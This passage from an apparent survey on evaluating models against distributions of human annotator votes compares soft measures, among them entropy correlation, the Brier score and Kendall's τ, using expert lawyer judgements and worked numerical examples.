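For RoBERTa, the table gives little reason to prefer soft measures. Ordinary micro F1 agreed with the lawyers almost as well as soft micro F1 did, and better than the Jensen–Shannon score, which came fifth of six. For Llama, the soft measures did better, but no correlation was statistically significant. With 13 methods, the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.84 for the Jensen–Shannon score, the best measure (0.539), and from about −0.46 to 0.63 for entropy correlation, one of the worst (0.125). These intervals overlap so much that they hardly separate the two measures.

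The lawyers' rankings of the 13 training methods were also almost uncorrelated between the two models (rank correlation −0.07). Training on soft macro F1 came first for RoBERTa and last for Llama. Training on vote shares came fifth for RoBERTa and first for Llama, and training on majority labels came eighth and fourth. The best method may depend on the model, but noise is also a likely explanation, because each pair of methods was compared on only three or four texts.

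The soft measures compare a forecast with the spread of opinions, but each lawyer judged which forecast was more accurate just after giving their own answer. Their preferences may therefore depend more on their own opinion than on the spread. For example, a lawyer who saw only a tenancy problem might prefer a forecast that gives tenancy a probability of 0.9 to one that gives it 0.5 and a second area 0.4, even if half of the other lawyers chose the second area.

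MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university where one of the researchers works, takes the good result for soft micro F1 as a sign that the measure captures something real. That fits the RoBERTa result better than the Llama one. The article also notes that the test uses a single private dataset. Kurniawan and colleagues cannot release the texts because some cases are so unusual that readers could identify the people involved, so other researchers cannot repeat the test. It is unclear whether the results carry over to tasks with one label per item, such as NLI.

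### The dispute over entropy correlation

Entropy correlation was the only measure without a significant correlation for RoBERTa. In the simulation, its correlation with the other measures never exceeded 0.16. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore call it an outlier and a poor measure, but Kohli calls it the clearest signal in his comparison of soft labels with label smoothing.

Entropy correlation does not depend on which labels receive the probability. Suppose 70 people choose entailment, 20 neutral and 10 contradiction, and a model predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 for the same labels. Both distributions have an entropy of 1.16 bits, but the TVD is 0.6 and the model's top label is the one people chose least. If the model swaps the largest and smallest shares like this on every item, its entropy correlation is still 1.

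Entropy correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of uncertainty. If the votes on three items have entropies of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 bits and the model's predictions have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is again 1, although the model is too certain on all three. Many different forecasts therefore share the best possible score, which is why Kurniawan and colleagues excluded it from their training objectives.

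Entropy correlation measures whether a model is more uncertain about the items that people dispute. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* reports it alongside KL divergence because KL does not show this directly. Kohli needed it for the same purpose, because label smoothing improved KL and the Brier score without teaching the model which items are ambiguous. He adds that different measures suit different questions and that none should be preferred everywhere.

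The lawyers compared two forecasts for one text at a time, so their test could hardly have rewarded a model for being less certain about texts that divide lawyers more. The low correlation shows that entropy correlation is a poor guide to which forecast an expert will prefer, but it is little evidence of whether the measure finds disputed cases. The simulation is also weak evidence against the measure, because random predictions can match the entropy of random votes only by coincidence.

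The majority-label baselines of Kurniawan and colleagues show that entropy correlation can add information. On offensive tweets, the smaller model and Llama had nearly equal accuracy (80.9% and 81.0%), but the smaller model had higher soft accuracy (0.811 against 0.770) and higher entropy correlation (0.379 against 0.215). On the legal texts, RoBERTa and Llama had nearly the same soft micro F1, but entropy correlation was 0.394 for RoBERTa and 0.279 for Llama.

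A high distance can also come from items that annotators agree on. Inoshita and colleagues tested their language models on Reddit comments whose annotators all agreed about the emotion. The models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, against 0.10 for the RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset. Much of the language models' error therefore did not come from human disagreement, and they need to label clear comments more accurately as well as estimate uncertainty better.

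Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, group their measures by what each one shows about the annotators' votes. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Five annotators judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration contained one. Every fine-tuned model had an F1 of about 0.67, regardless of the amount of data, the added features or the type of label. A model that predicts how many of the five annotators will say yes matched the baseline on F1 and improved on every measure of the shape of the vote distribution.

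That model predicts a leaning and, separately, its confidence in that leaning. It might predict an average of 60% yes votes for each of two tweets. If it has very high confidence in the 60% for the first, the chance that all five readers agree is about 9%. If for the second it gives most of the probability to nearly everyone saying yes or nearly everyone saying no, unanimity can be more likely than not, even though the average is still 60%. A single predicted share cannot represent this difference, and soft accuracy does not measure it.

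### Demands on a good measure

Measures can also be tested on their mathematical properties, not only on their agreement with experts. In 2024, Rizzi and colleagues proposed properties that an ideal soft measure should have and checked existing measures against them. Their assessment led LeWiDi to move away from cross-entropy. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, Rizzi and colleagues also found the measures they examined limited for fair comparisons when there are more than two labels.

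Cross-entropy can be high even for a good forecast. A perfect forecast of the 62/25/13 item scores 0.91 nats, while an imperfect forecast of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for a unanimous item scores 0.22. This makes scores on different datasets hard to compare.

For yes-or-no labels, the Manhattan and Euclidean distances favoured in the assessment are equivalent. If the predicted share of yes is off by d, the Manhattan distance is 2d and the Euclidean distance is about 1.41d, so they always rank models the same way. With three labels, the rankings can differ. If the votes split 40/30/30, forecasts of 70/0/30 and 70/15/15 both have a Manhattan distance of 0.6, but their Euclidean distances are 0.42 and 0.37. Euclidean distance is lower here because the same total error is spread over more labels.

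Four properties separate the measures discussed so far:

| Measure | Only an exact forecast gets the best score | Best score is the same on every item | Scores have a worst value | An exact forecast is still best, on average, against single votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jensen–Shannon score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| KL divergence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
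| Cross-entropy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brier score against vote shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy correlation | No | Has no score for single items | Yes | Undefined |

The Brier score meets all four demands, but the lawyers' test did not include it. Kurniawan and colleagues also left out KL divergence and cross-entropy, because they expected them to correlate highly with measures they had kept. That may not hold for trained models, since KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance ranked the nine ChaosNLI classifiers differently.

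### Scoring the order of the labels

In *Threading the Needle*, Chen and colleagues argue that many applications need the right order of the labels more than exact shares. They add that people sometimes accept several answers or none, which shares that must add up to 1 represent badly. They propose comparing a model's ranking with the human one by rank correlation. One such measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of labels:

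τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / (all pairs)

With three labels there are three pairs, so τ can only be −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1 when there are no ties. The forecast that reversed 70/20/10 scores −1, so τ reflects the error that entropy correlation misses. Model C, which swapped entailment and neutral on the 62/25/13 item, scores ⅓. RankCS is stricter. It is the share of items with an identical ranking, so Model C's forecast would not count as a match.

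Chen and colleagues tried this on the VariErr items with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. When they added the annotators' explanations to its prompt, the average τ rose from 0.50 to 0.74, while the average TVD fell only from 0.278 to 0.245. The explanations evidently helped the judge more with the rankings than with the shares. The comparison is inexact because the judge stated the rankings directly, while the shares came from its scores for the answer letters.

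Rankings ignore the size of the gaps between vote shares, so a forecast of 35/33/32 for votes of 70/20/10 gets a perfect τ of 1 despite a TVD of 0.35. They are also sensitive to small changes in close votes. If votes are 51/47/2, three people switching from the first answer to the second would lower the τ of an unchanged forecast from 1 to ⅓.
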